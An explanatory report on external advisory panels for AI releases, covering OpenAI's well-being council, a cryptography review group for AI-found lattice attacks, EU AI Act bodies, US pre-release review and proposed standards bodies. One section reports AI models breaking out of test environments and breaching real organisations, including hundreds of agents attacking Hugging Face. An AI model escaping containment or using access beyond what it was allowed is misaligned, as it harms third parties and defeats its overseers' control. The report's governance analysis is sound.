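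The council's brief was broad, but its members were soon considering a particular product. On the day OpenAI announced the council, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on X that ChatGPT would get an adult mode. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* quotes Altman as wanting to "treat adult users like adults". The mode would allow sexual conversations in text but not explicit images, audio or video. So OpenAI was planning to lift a restriction on its model's output, for some users, in early 2026.

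OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January, and the members unanimously opposed it, according to The Decoder, which cites a Wall Street Journal report. They thought AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot, and that minors would find a way to access it. One member warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", a reference to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT.

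It is not clear how much the members had seen, including whether they knew the error rate of the system meant to keep minors out. At one point the system mistook under-age users for adults about 12% of the time, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which summarises the same newspaper report. ChatGPT had around 100 million teenage users, so that error rate could have let in about 12 million of them. If the council had this figure, its second objection was correct at the time. Otherwise, OpenAI had withheld or overlooked the most useful evidence on the question.

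OpenAI kept working on adult mode after the briefing, but the planned launch date passed. By mid-March the company had postponed the launch indefinitely while still promising to release the feature, which was not what the council had advised. The faulty age check was also reason enough for a delay, so OpenAI might have waited even if all eight council members had been in favour. The advice may have helped employees who already had doubts. Altman had announced the feature without telling his own staff, and anyone who wanted to slow it down could have cited a unanimous vote from outside experts.

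The council was in a weak position because Altman had publicly promised the product three months before the members gave their view on it. Accepting their advice would have meant breaking a promise to customers. The cryptographers who advised on the National Security Agency's concerns in 1980 had a similar problem, because their instructions assumed that some restraint was needed. OpenAI could have asked its experts before making the announcement.

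OpenAI could still reasonably have disagreed with the council. Psychologists have expertise on whether erotica makes lonely people dependent on a chatbot, but not on whether adults should be free to take that risk, and no council member represented the customers who wanted the feature. The public learned of the vote from a newspaper, although OpenAI could have published the advice itself and explained why it put more weight on adults' freedom.

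### The cryptographers

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers, is the closest of these panels to frontier AI research because its first task was to judge discoveries that an AI model had made. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography that used results from unreleased Claude models. The group published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* the same day.

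A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Some lattice problems, such as finding the grid point nearest to a given spot, seem to be extremely hard in high dimensions even for a quantum computer, and cryptographers have built codes that rely on this difficulty. Two American standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, use structured lattices, which have an extra algebraic pattern. The pattern makes the codes more efficient but might also give an attacker something to exploit.

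One of the papers describes a quantum algorithm that exploits the extra pattern in structured lattices. It solves some structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. The algorithm is therefore faster than older attacks if the keys are large enough, but it is much slower at the key sizes people use. The other three papers increased Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices, which lack the extra pattern.

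It is unclear who convened the group. Anthropic shared its findings privately with several cryptographers on 16 November, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption* (2026). The next day Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who later joined the group, hosted a workshop on lattices at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, CryptoPotato's *Cryptographers Call AI-Encryption Break Claims Overhyped* reports. Many of the attendees appeared on the group's website at the end of the month, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026).

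An Anthropic engineer, Steve Weis, drew attention to the site on 29 November but described it as "an independent review group for cryptography work, not an Anthropic group". The researchers most likely organised themselves after some of them had seen the drafts. If so, Anthropic did not choose the whole panel, but its choice of early readers probably influenced who joined.

The members set themselves the broad task of offering advice on how to disclose a newly found weakness, inform those affected and plan for resilience, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). They serve in a personal capacity. Free Press Journal's *'Not An Anthropic Group'* (2026) noted that the group's website did not explain how it would choose cases or publish its findings, or whether it had any formal authority.

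IT之家's *松口气* (2026) lists the fields of 21 members, eight of whom work on lattices. One of the eight, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, helped design both standards. Others have ties to cryptocurrency firms, which were nervous about the results. These people had a professional interest in good news, though it would be hard to find anyone else able to check the mathematics in two weeks. They also expected the attack to improve, so their assessment was not entirely reassuring.

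### What the group saw and advised

The group judged that the attack fell far short of breaking either standard. It would take a "galactic" number of quantum operations, a number with at least 302 digits, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). Three researchers who had reviewed the paper told NPR that a computer capable of the attack would need more atoms than the observable universe contains.

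Most of the recommendations were for people who use or set the standards. The group advised them to keep moving to codes that resist quantum computers, because much smaller quantum machines would be able to break the older codes still in use. It suggested choosing the highest security level an application can support, combining codes based on different mathematics, and building systems so that a broken code is easy to replace. It also urged the US standards agency, NIST, to approve a wider variety of codes, including less efficient ones.

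The group advised AI companies to share their findings, including what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each. The group needed this information itself. Part of the good news was that Anthropic had found no better attack by ordinary computers on the main lattice systems, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. A failed search is informative only if somebody searched hard, and Anthropic knew much more than the reviewers did about how hard it had searched. In an article on 20 November, one member, Chris Peikert, had asked for reports of failed attacks. He had also asked the companies to give academic cryptographers access to their most capable models, so that outsiders could run such searches themselves.

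The public evidence doesn't show whether the group influenced what Anthropic published. Some members had the drafts for two weeks, long enough to suggest corrections or ask for a delay, but neither Anthropic nor the group has disclosed any comments on them, and the assessment assumed publication. Anthropic also chose what to release, since it described the full papers and proofs as the most impactful ones. Two statements quoted by thezvi in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* show that Anthropic's own advice to users was much like the group's, including the combined codes and the replaceable systems. The group is known only to have judged the consequences of the results. There is no sign that Anthropic asked it whether the models that found the attack were safe to release.

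Anthropic had managed without such a group in July, when Claude Mythos Preview helped to find a weakness in HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. CyberScoop reported that the weakness halved HAWK's effective key strength, and the designers later withdrew the scheme. That case was simpler because HAWK was still a candidate and its designers could withdraw it themselves. ML-KEM and ML-DSA are already standards, and no single team can remove them from the systems that use them, so a panel that can address everyone running those systems at once is more useful.

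### Secrecy before the announcement

The two weeks of private review ended in a public scare. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on 25 November that AI companies were almost certainly holding back major discoveries in cryptography. When Weis posted his link four days later, the group had written on its site that a statement was "forthcoming", without giving its subject. The post had drawn more than 1.9 million views by midday, and some users speculated that Anthropic was about to announce a major cryptography finding.

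The same day, Charles Hoskinson, the founder of the cryptocurrency Cardano, said he had been briefed on the paper and posted a hash of its title, as Anthropic had done in April with its unpatched software flaws. But Hoskinson had not added any random text to the title before hashing it, so anyone could try likely titles until one produced the same hash. Somebody had found the title by 7:10 on Monday morning.

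Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received a draft, reassured cryptocurrency owners before the papers came out. He then asked why Anthropic had permitted an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left the reassurance to people like him, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond*, put more of the blame on the commentators, arguing that they could have waited for the disclosure. Thezvi likewise thought the critics were holding Anthropic responsible for other people's coverage.

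Kobeissi has the better case, because people whose money depends on a code will not wait patiently while experts hint at a breakthrough. Three days before publication, Aaronson wrote that the coming result would not endanger systems in use, but a blogger's assurance carries less weight than one from people who have formally reviewed the work. The group could have replaced "forthcoming" on its website with one sentence saying the same. This was a poor start for a group that existed partly to advise on how to tell affected people about a weakness, though it had been public for only a day.

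On 2 December, American security agencies and a group of large companies urged everyone to switch to the newer codes faster. Thezvi attributes the warnings to unpublished discoveries by OpenAI and Anthropic, separate from the four papers. It is not publicly known whether the review group saw any of these discoveries. The group's assessment was sound for the papers it had, but a reader on 30 November could easily have taken it as a verdict on everything the companies had found.

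### Advice and action

| Panel | What it considered | Advice | What the company did | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's council, 2019 | General ethics | None | Dissolved it after nine days | Whether Google would have followed advice |
| Axon's board, 2019 | Product: face recognition on body cameras | Do not use it | Agreed | Whether Axon would have gone ahead otherwise |
| Axon's board, 2022 | Product: police trial of Taser drones | Against, 8 to 4 | Announced a larger plan, then paused it | How far the resignations caused the pause |
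| Meta's Oversight Board, 2021 | Trump's suspension, and related policy | Binding order to set a proper penalty; 19 recommendations | Set two years; promised to carry out 15 in full | How the advice would have fared without a duty to respond |
| Meta's Oversight Board, 2026 | General ethics: political refusals by ten models | Disclose government pressure and explain refusals | Unknown | Why the models refused |
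| OpenAI's council, 2026 | Product: adult mode in ChatGPT | Unanimously against | Kept working on it, then postponed the launch | What the members saw; whether they affected the delay |
| Cryptography Incident Review Group, 2026 | Research: consequences of the lattice results | Keep moving to newer codes; AI companies should report failed attacks too | Published the papers with similar advice to users | Who convened it; whether members changed the papers |

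## What can government panels and proposed standards bodies do about a release?

Anthropic had no duty to answer the cryptographers who assessed its lattice results in November 2026. The European Union has created by law a panel of outside experts that can start a process that ends with a model's withdrawal from the market, although the panel cannot order the withdrawal itself. The US government also reviews frontier models before release, but it has not announced an outside panel to advise it. Company leaders and scientists have proposed several other bodies, most of which do not exist yet.

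### The European Union's sixty experts

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, powers over companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which it exercises mostly through its AI Office. *Article 68* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) provides for a scientific panel whose members warn the AI Office about systemic risks, help it develop tests and advise it on how to classify models. A systemic risk is one that comes from the abilities of the most capable models and could cause large-scale harm, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights.

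The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules for membership. The Commission appoints up to 60 experts who have answered a public call, for renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must be nationals of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Each of these countries gets between one and three seats, provided it has a suitable applicant. While serving, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They also declare any interests that might compromise them, including those of close relatives, and the panel's secretariat publishes the declarations.

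The European Commission appointed the first 60 members in June 2026. Most of them work at universities. Every member state has at least one expert on the panel, and eleven members come from outside the EU, including two Americans, two Canadians and a Chinese researcher. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës of Belgium is vice-chair. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian deep learning pioneer, is probably the best-known member.

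In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, wrote that member states had forced the national quotas on the Commission. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply an expert on the most advanced models, though both now have a member. He also wanted more people on the panel who had tested such models from outside the companies. A weak appointment would do little harm to most of the panel's work, because teams of three carry out individual tasks and the Commission can choose their members for expertise. It would matter more in a vote of the full panel, where every member counts equally.

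The conflict rule applies only during the term of office. Someone who left an AI company the month before can join the panel, and a member can go to work for one after the term ends. A stricter rule could keep out many of the people who understand frontier models, because they learned about them by working for a developer.

### From an alert to a withdrawal

The panel's strongest tool is a qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office. According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, a page of its online edition of the Act, the panel may send one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for having systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk have extra duties. The Act's main criterion for systemic risk is the amount of computing used in training, with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. An alert must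 name a contact at the provider, describe the facts and give reasons.

Panel members can start work on an alert without a request from the AI Office. To issue it, they need a simple majority, which is 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. An earlier draft of the rules required a larger majority. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, objected in its *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) that this threshold was too high for a warning that does not force the Commission to act.

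Once the AI Office has all the information it wants, it has two weeks to decide what to do. It can close the alert or act on it. If it acts, it first informs the AI Board, where the member states are represented, and then chooses from three sets of powers.

The Commission can request documents and information from the provider under Article 91. The AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, and an alert from the panel is one of the legal grounds for doing so. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint panel members to run the tests. An expert who voted for an alert might therefore test the same model, with some incentive to confirm the original suspicion.

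The power that matters most for a release is in Article 93, which lets the Commission request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may also request measures to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can fine a provider that refuses, and Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) puts the maximum at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office can also negotiate with the provider before the Commission makes a request. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

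The Commission gained these enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and can use them without an alert. Developers do not need its approval before a launch, so it would mostly act on models that people already use. Enforcement after launch is slower than the American order of June. It would still work against a model that runs on its developer's own computers, but it would achieve much less once a model's weights are public.

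### How far does the panel depend on the AI Office?

The AI Office helps run the panel that advises it. It provides the secretariat jointly with the Commission's research service, and the panel needs the secretariat's agreement to adopt its rules of procedure. The Commission also selects the members, formally appoints the chair they recommend, and assigns most of the tasks.

Access to evidence is a more serious problem. If the panel needs a company's documents, the member leading the task must get the support of a third of the panel, or 20 people. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking account of trade secrets. Only the lead member and two colleagues may see any documents the company provides. The other 57 members would presumably have to rely on a summary when voting on an alert. The American cryptography study group of 1980 had a similar handicap.

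The rules on pay also favour the AI Office's priorities. Experts are paid for tasks the office requests, but apparently not for preparing an alert on their own initiative. Many would prepare one anyway if they thought a model was dangerous, but a thorough alert would take a lot of work, and the experts have other jobs.

The Future of Life Institute had asked for two safeguards that the final rules lack. It wanted the panel's alerts to be made public without naming the model or its provider, and it wanted the AI Office to publish a summary of each decision on whether to act. The final rules require the secretariat to publish opinions and recommendations, with exceptions for trade secrets and the EU's strategic interests, but this requirement does not mention alerts. The AI Office must give the panel reasons when it refuses a request for information, but no equivalent rule applies when it closes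 an alert.

This mistake could easily be fixed with a short public summary, which would reveal few secrets. Without one, the AI Office could close one alert after another while the public assumed that the experts had found nothing wrong.

### The panel's first six months

There is no public record of any qualified alert as of early December 2026. The AI Office does not have to disclose alerts, so this is only moderate evidence that the panel hasn't issued any.

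The panel has had some influence in another way. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that two models had generated more than 700 agents, which worked together on the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached real organisations during security tests, because somebody had left a supposedly isolated test environment connected to the internet.

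The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned security, outside testing and how companies monitor their models after release. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, to discuss models that had escaped control. It then contributed questions to a further round of requests, which went to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to describe every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the breach had affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result.

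Outside experts can usefully help write the questions, a role few of the earlier panels had. But the companies still provide the answers. Virkkunen told reporters that companies must report such incidents and had done so, yet the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. If so, even an honest reply to the panel's questions could be incomplete.

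In an open letter, three policy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow the Commission's information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They also wanted the EU to be able to check companies' claims for itself. Virkkunen has said formal investigations are possible.

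### The forum of stakeholders

The AI Act also created an advisory forum, whose members represent different interests as well as giving expert advice. Under Article 67, the Commission must balance commercial and non-commercial interests in the membership, and large and small companies. The EU's fundamental rights and cybersecurity agencies and three European standards organisations have permanent seats. The forum meets at least twice a year and publishes an annual report. It writes opinions when the Commission or the AI Board asks for them, but it has no power to issue an alert.

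The European Commission chose 174 members from more than 700 applications. At their meeting on 16 November, the members elected two co-chairs, one from the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology Europe and one from Starkdata, a Portuguese AI company. They also considered advising on AI companions and AI agents.

Non-profit organisations hold only 36 of the forum's seats, about a fifth, according to ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026). ECNL, a legal group that supports civil society and has a member on the forum, fears the forum could become another lobbying channel for AI businesses. ECNL also complains that the Commission took nine months to choose the members after applications closed, so the forum missed the chance to comment on important guidelines and amendments to the Act.

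The balance of seats matters less for a release than for those guidelines, because nobody is likely to ask 174 people whether to release a particular model. Still, separating the two bodies was sensible, because a company that sells AI systems can tell the forum how a withdrawal would affect its customers without having a vote on whether the model is dangerous.

### The American review before release

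President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to design a classified method for testing models' hacking abilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The NSA's director uses the results to determine whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before release.

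Participation is voluntary. Tech Policy Press reports that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or advance approval, although some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves American medicines. An official told CBS News in August that the framework was final (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House had still not published it by mid-October, when Conner (2026) listed what remained unclear in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*. Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, or whether it barred developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a ban could cause trouble in Europe, where the Commission can demand access to a model.

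No outside adviser has a publicly known formal role in these reviews. Under the order, developers may give "trusted partners" early access, but these are users who can strengthen their own defences with the model. Two other arrangements involve outsiders, though neither gives them a say in a particular release. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that members of a consortium run by the US standards agency commented on voluntary guidance for AI incidents. In October, Trump announced a group of senior officials, the Super Intelligence Force, which is to consult companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. It is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI around the beginning of February 2027.

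There is a reasonable case for some of this secrecy. Publishing a detailed test of whether a model can break into a power grid would help someone planning such an attack and reveal to foreign governments what American agencies can detect. A developer that knew the exact questions could also train its model to get the score it wanted. De Mooy, one of the framework's critics, accepts that the government should classify some technical detail.

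She objects to keeping the rest secret as well. She points out that for decades the government published the limits in its export rules, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods classified. It could likewise say which abilities trigger a review of an AI model. She would accept a published computing threshold as a first screen but not as a definition of danger, because developers can add abilities cheaply after the main training run. She also wants written reasons, a right of appeal to another authority, and yearly figures on how many models the government has reviewed and with what results.

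De Mooy is right about most of this. A developer can't exploit a yearly total, and companies could already guess that a review will cover hacking. Her proposal to let a model go ahead by default when the thirty days run out is more debatable, because a dangerous ability may take longer to find. But she would let the government hold a model back for longer if it named a legal power and stated its grounds.

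The review has no formal power to stop a release. But Conner's title calls the system de facto licensing, which seems fair if no company feels able to refuse after the June shutdown. A real licensing system would at least publish its conditions and would normally allow appeals.

### Who would have the last word?

The other arrangements differ mainly in who would make the final decision. The table compares them with the European and American systems as of early December 2026.

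| Arrangement | Final authority | Does it exist? | Voluntary for developers? | Could it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | European Commission | Yes | No | The Commission could, mostly after launch |
| EU advisory forum | European Commission | Yes | Its advice binds nobody | No |
| US review under Order 14409 | The developer, formally | Yes, unpublished | Yes | Not by itself |
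| Community review board, 2022 | The developer | No | Yes | No |
| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | The company | Signed | Yes | Only if the company chose to |
| Hassabis's standards body, July 2026 | The body, under US government oversight | No | At first | Once its tests became compulsory |
| Amodei's federal agency, June 2026 | The agency | No | No | Yes |
| Scientists' proposed body, October 2026 | Unclear | No | Apparently not | Perhaps, through containment rules |

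In early 2022, some developers were publishing their models' weights while others gave researchers no access, and they had no shared norms for choosing between the two. That May, Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani, Kathleen Creel and Rob Reich of Stanford University made the most modest proposal, a review board drawn from the research community. A researcher would apply for access to a model and explain the purpose and the risks, the board would make a recommendation, and the developer would decide.

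The board would have built up precedents, so that each developer did not have to invent its own policy. But it was meant for researchers who wanted to study a model, and it would have struggled to choose among the companies that wanted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. No such board appears to have been set up.

Outsiders could also give advice much earlier. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, and then to oversee them. They found it "chilling" that Google alone decided where one of its thresholds lay and whether a model had crossed it. A panel that sets a limit before the model exists is under less pressure than one that sees the finished model a week before launch. But nobody knows in advance exactly how a dangerous ability will appear,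 so somebody will still have to judge whether a given model has exceeded the limit.

### Auditors and directors

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, calls what appears to be the same document the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

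The companies promised to adopt internal controls to monitor what their models can do and how they behave, and to give an internal team the power to make sure the controls work. They also promised that an outside auditor would evaluate the controls and the team, and that an independent committee of each company's board of directors would oversee the team and consider the auditor's reports.

MeriTalk's *Trump's AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would help police one another. Cato thinks the accord may also have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, could punish a company for breaking a public promise. But Cato also points out that nobody has defined "robust" controls or said what penalties the government may impose. A new developer that never signed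 would have no obligations under the accord.

Cato sees an advantage in letting companies choose their own auditors, since this avoids a slow system of government licences. But an auditor who is too strict may lose the client. Bill Wright of the data storage company Everpure told MeriTalk that auditors would need to see what data went into a model, how the model had changed and what it did once in use. Without that access, an auditor could confirm that a company had a safety team but learn little about whether its latest model was safe.

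The directors could stop a release, since they can overrule the chief executive, but the four promises don't require them to. The accord is voluntary, like Byron Price's wartime press code, but unlike the code it has no official to answer questions and name offenders.

### A standards body or a federal agency

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his plan for a standards body in July 2026. TechCentral, a South African technology news site, reports that he modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The industry funds it and the government oversees it. AI companies would likewise pay for the new body. Independent technical experts would make up most of its board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers.

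The standards body would at first have only an advisory role. Developers would voluntarily submit their models to it, up to thirty days before release, for tests of dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking, biology and deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, the body could block the deployment in the United States of any frontier model that failed them. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

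The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan within a day or so. Hassabis wanted the body working before the end of the year, but there was no public sign of it by early December.

A majority of independent experts is a good start, but the body would depend on the companies for money, access and probably many of its staff. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, doubts that the voluntary stage would achieve much. He says international bodies that set rules for banks succeeded because countries that ignored them faced real consequences. He also warns that a process limited to the companies would solve the companies' problems while giving governments political cover.

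The new body would not necessarily have prevented the June shutdown either. A published test before launch would have given Anthropic and the government firmer evidence to argue about, but the Commerce Department could still have acted on its own. Hassabis also wants the rules to cover every frontier model, wherever it comes from, but he does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers comply. TechCentral adds that African countries would have no say in which models reached them.

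Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers a government agency. In June he proposed one like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, with legal power to block unsafe models. This has a real advantage over giving a private body a veto, because final authority would rest with officials who answer to elected politicians and whose decisions the courts can normally review. The agency would need a law from Congress, and the administration has shown little enthusiasm for the idea. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June, told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI". A blocking power would also be dangerous if an administration used it against companies it disliked, so the grounds for using it would have to be narrow.

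### The scientists' letter

About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter in October 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Infostart, they argued that the promises companies had made at the White House were not enough. They proposed a body that would set industry-wide containment standards and keep a public register of serious incidents. Developers would at first have to keep frontier models isolated from outside networks and under independent supervision.

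This isolation would delay a release, since nobody can sell access to a model with no connection to the outside world. It is less clear who would decide that the isolation could end.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, did not sign. He thinks the recent incidents point mainly to engineering mistakes, not to a threat to humanity's existence. He may be right about the causes, since Anthropic blamed a misconfigured test environment. But this is a weak objection to the register, because engineers can learn from one another's mistakes only if they hear about them. In November the European Commission was still finding out about some incidents from the newspapers.

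## Who should sit on a panel, and what should it publish?

The European Union put its AI experts on one body and its stakeholders on another. A developer or government agency that wants a single panel has to decide whom to appoint and how much of its work to publish. American law has regulated both decisions for the government's own advisers since 1972. There is also evidence from medicine on whether advisers with financial ties to a company vote in its favour.

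### Experts and stakeholders

An expert on a release panel estimates risks, such as how much easier a model would make it to break into a hospital's computers, and other experts can check the estimate. A stakeholder represents people the decision affects, such as the hospital's managers, who may want to use the same model to find weak points in their own systems. A stakeholder's account of how a restriction would harm those people may be accurate but leave out the harm to everyone else.

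US federal agencies hold experts and stakeholders on advisory panels to different rules (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024, *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*). An agency normally appoints an expert as a "special government employee", who works for it no more than 130 days a year. These members must use their own judgment on the government's behalf, disclose their finances and resolve any conflict of interest. An agency appoints a stakeholder as a "representative" of a recognisable group, such as an industry or the labour unions. Agencies expect representatives to be biased, so they don't review them for conflicts of interest.

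GAO's *Federal Advisory Committees*, a 2004 report by Congress's auditors, criticised some agencies for appointing experts as "representatives" of their own fields, which let the agencies skip the conflict-of-interest review. An AI company could make the same mistake by appointing one of its paid consultants to represent "the security community".

A mixed panel can work in principle if each seat has a stated purpose. By law, the federal commission on childhood vaccines has nine voting members. Three are health professionals, at least two of them paediatricians. Three come from the general public, including at least two legal representatives of children whom a vaccine injured or killed. The other three are lawyers, including at least one who has represented injured people and at least one who has represented manufacturers. Neither the injured nor the manufacturers can win a vote alone. A panel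 on gated access to a model could likewise reserve one seat for an organisation that has access and another for one still waiting for it.

Still, not every member should vote on every question. People who can read the test results should decide whether a model makes attacks easier. A bank's representative should not vote on that, but the bank's view is relevant to who should get the model first. OpenAI's council on well-being had experts but lacked anyone to represent customers.

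### Design options for a company's panel

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, list the choices an AI company faces when it creates one. They base their preferences on argument and a few examples, mainly the boards at Meta, Google and Axon, and did not test any of the options. The paper also covers boards made up of a company's own employees. Employees can get information more easily, but the company can punish them or disband the board.

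| Choice | Options | What might follow |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The company's directors choose the first members, or a special committee does; later the panel or the directors fill vacancies | A panel that chooses its own new members is more independent |
| Terms | Fixed or open-ended, renewable or not; Meta's board has three-year terms, renewable twice | Members who want another term may try to please whoever grants it |
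| Removal | Only for a stated reason and by a special majority, or at the company's discretion | Easy removal lets a company punish unwelcome advice |
| Size | Most boards have 10 to 20 members | Small boards agree more easily, but one member's conflict of interest matters more |
| Time | Full-time, part-time, or an hour or two a week | Busy members can't study a complicated case |
| Pay | Nothing, expenses, fees or a salary | Unpaid experts have little time to give, and paid ones may depend on the company |
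| Voting | A majority of all members or of those present; sometimes two-thirds or unanimity | A high threshold makes it harder to give any advice |
| Information | Company reports, formal requests, talks with employees, outside auditors | A panel with one source can't tell what is missing |

Most of the consequences in the table are ones Schuett and colleagues expect, though they do not discuss the effect of renewable terms. Actual pay has varied a lot. Axon paid its members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, while members of Meta's board reportedly earn six-figure salaries. Schuett and colleagues prefer indirect funding, such as through Meta's trust, which the company pays into several years ahead.

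The voting rules could decide a case shortly before a launch. Suppose only seven of a panel's ten members can attend at short notice. A decision needs four votes if the rules require a majority of those present, but six if they require a majority of the whole panel. It also matters who can call a meeting, because a panel that meets only when the company invites it can do nothing about a danger the company would prefer not to discuss.

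Access to information probably matters more than anything else in the table. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company might withhold facts, deliver them late or hide an important one in a long document, sometimes without meaning to. They advise a board to compare several sources and to get to know a few trusted employees. Colonel Lohan in 1967 and the American cryptography group of 1980 both lacked information they needed to give good advice.

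A panel can also lead a company's testers to test less carefully, if they believe outsiders will catch whatever they miss. Schuett and colleagues suggest telling everyone clearly how much the board will check. A part-time panel that only reads summaries should say so in its advice.

### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

By 1970 the US government had so many advisory groups, run in so many ways, that a committee of the House of Representatives called for a common policy. Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) in 1972. Stuessy and Marchsteiner count 1,021 committees under it in the 2023 fiscal year. In 2020 the median committee had 16 members.

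The Act requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in its points of view and in the work it has to do. The Act, as quoted by the National Academies, also seeks to ensure that advice will not be "inappropriately influenced by the appointing authority or by any special interest". Both rules are meant to prevent the official who picks the members, or anyone with a stake in the outcome, from capturing the panel.

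Meetings are open unless there is a reason to close them. The agency must normally announce a meeting at least 15 days ahead, and anyone may send the committee a written statement. Under the U.S. Code, the committee must keep detailed minutes of who attended, what they discussed and what they concluded, and the public may inspect its working papers. Congress's auditors found in 2020 that some committees had neglected their minutes.

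The head of the agency can close all or part of a meeting on any of ten grounds set out in a separate law on open government, including classified defence information, trade secrets and personal privacy. The agency head must give the reasons in writing, and a committee that holds closed meetings must publish a summary of its activities at least once a year. A meeting about how a frontier model attacks computer networks could probably be closed to protect both classified information and trade secrets. Members may also gather facts or draft papers in private, since the government doesn't count preparatory work as a meeting.

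The Act is meant to prevent undue influence, but it gives the agency a lot of control. A federal official must attend every meeting, approves the agenda of most committees, and can adjourn a meeting in the public interest. Michael Osterholm of the biosecurity board complained about this kind of control in 2012.

Committees under the Act only advise, and federal officials make the final decision. Agencies generally don't have to respond to the advice, but if the president created the committee, he must tell Congress how he will act on its public recommendations or why he won't.

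### When the Act does not apply

FACA covers a group if the president or a federal agency establishes or "utilizes" it and at least one member is not a federal employee. An agency "utilizes" a group only if it manages or controls the group. OpenAI's council therefore falls outside the Act, and so would a panel that Anthropic appointed and ran, even if officials read its advice. If the Commerce Department chose the members of a panel on AI releases and set its agenda, the Act would apply unless Congress had made an exception.

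Groups made up entirely of federal officials are also exempt, and these presumably include the Super Intelligence Force that President Trump announced in October. Groups that meet only to exchange facts or to give each member's individual advice are exempt too. This last exemption is tempting for an agency that wants private advice from a few people it trusts.

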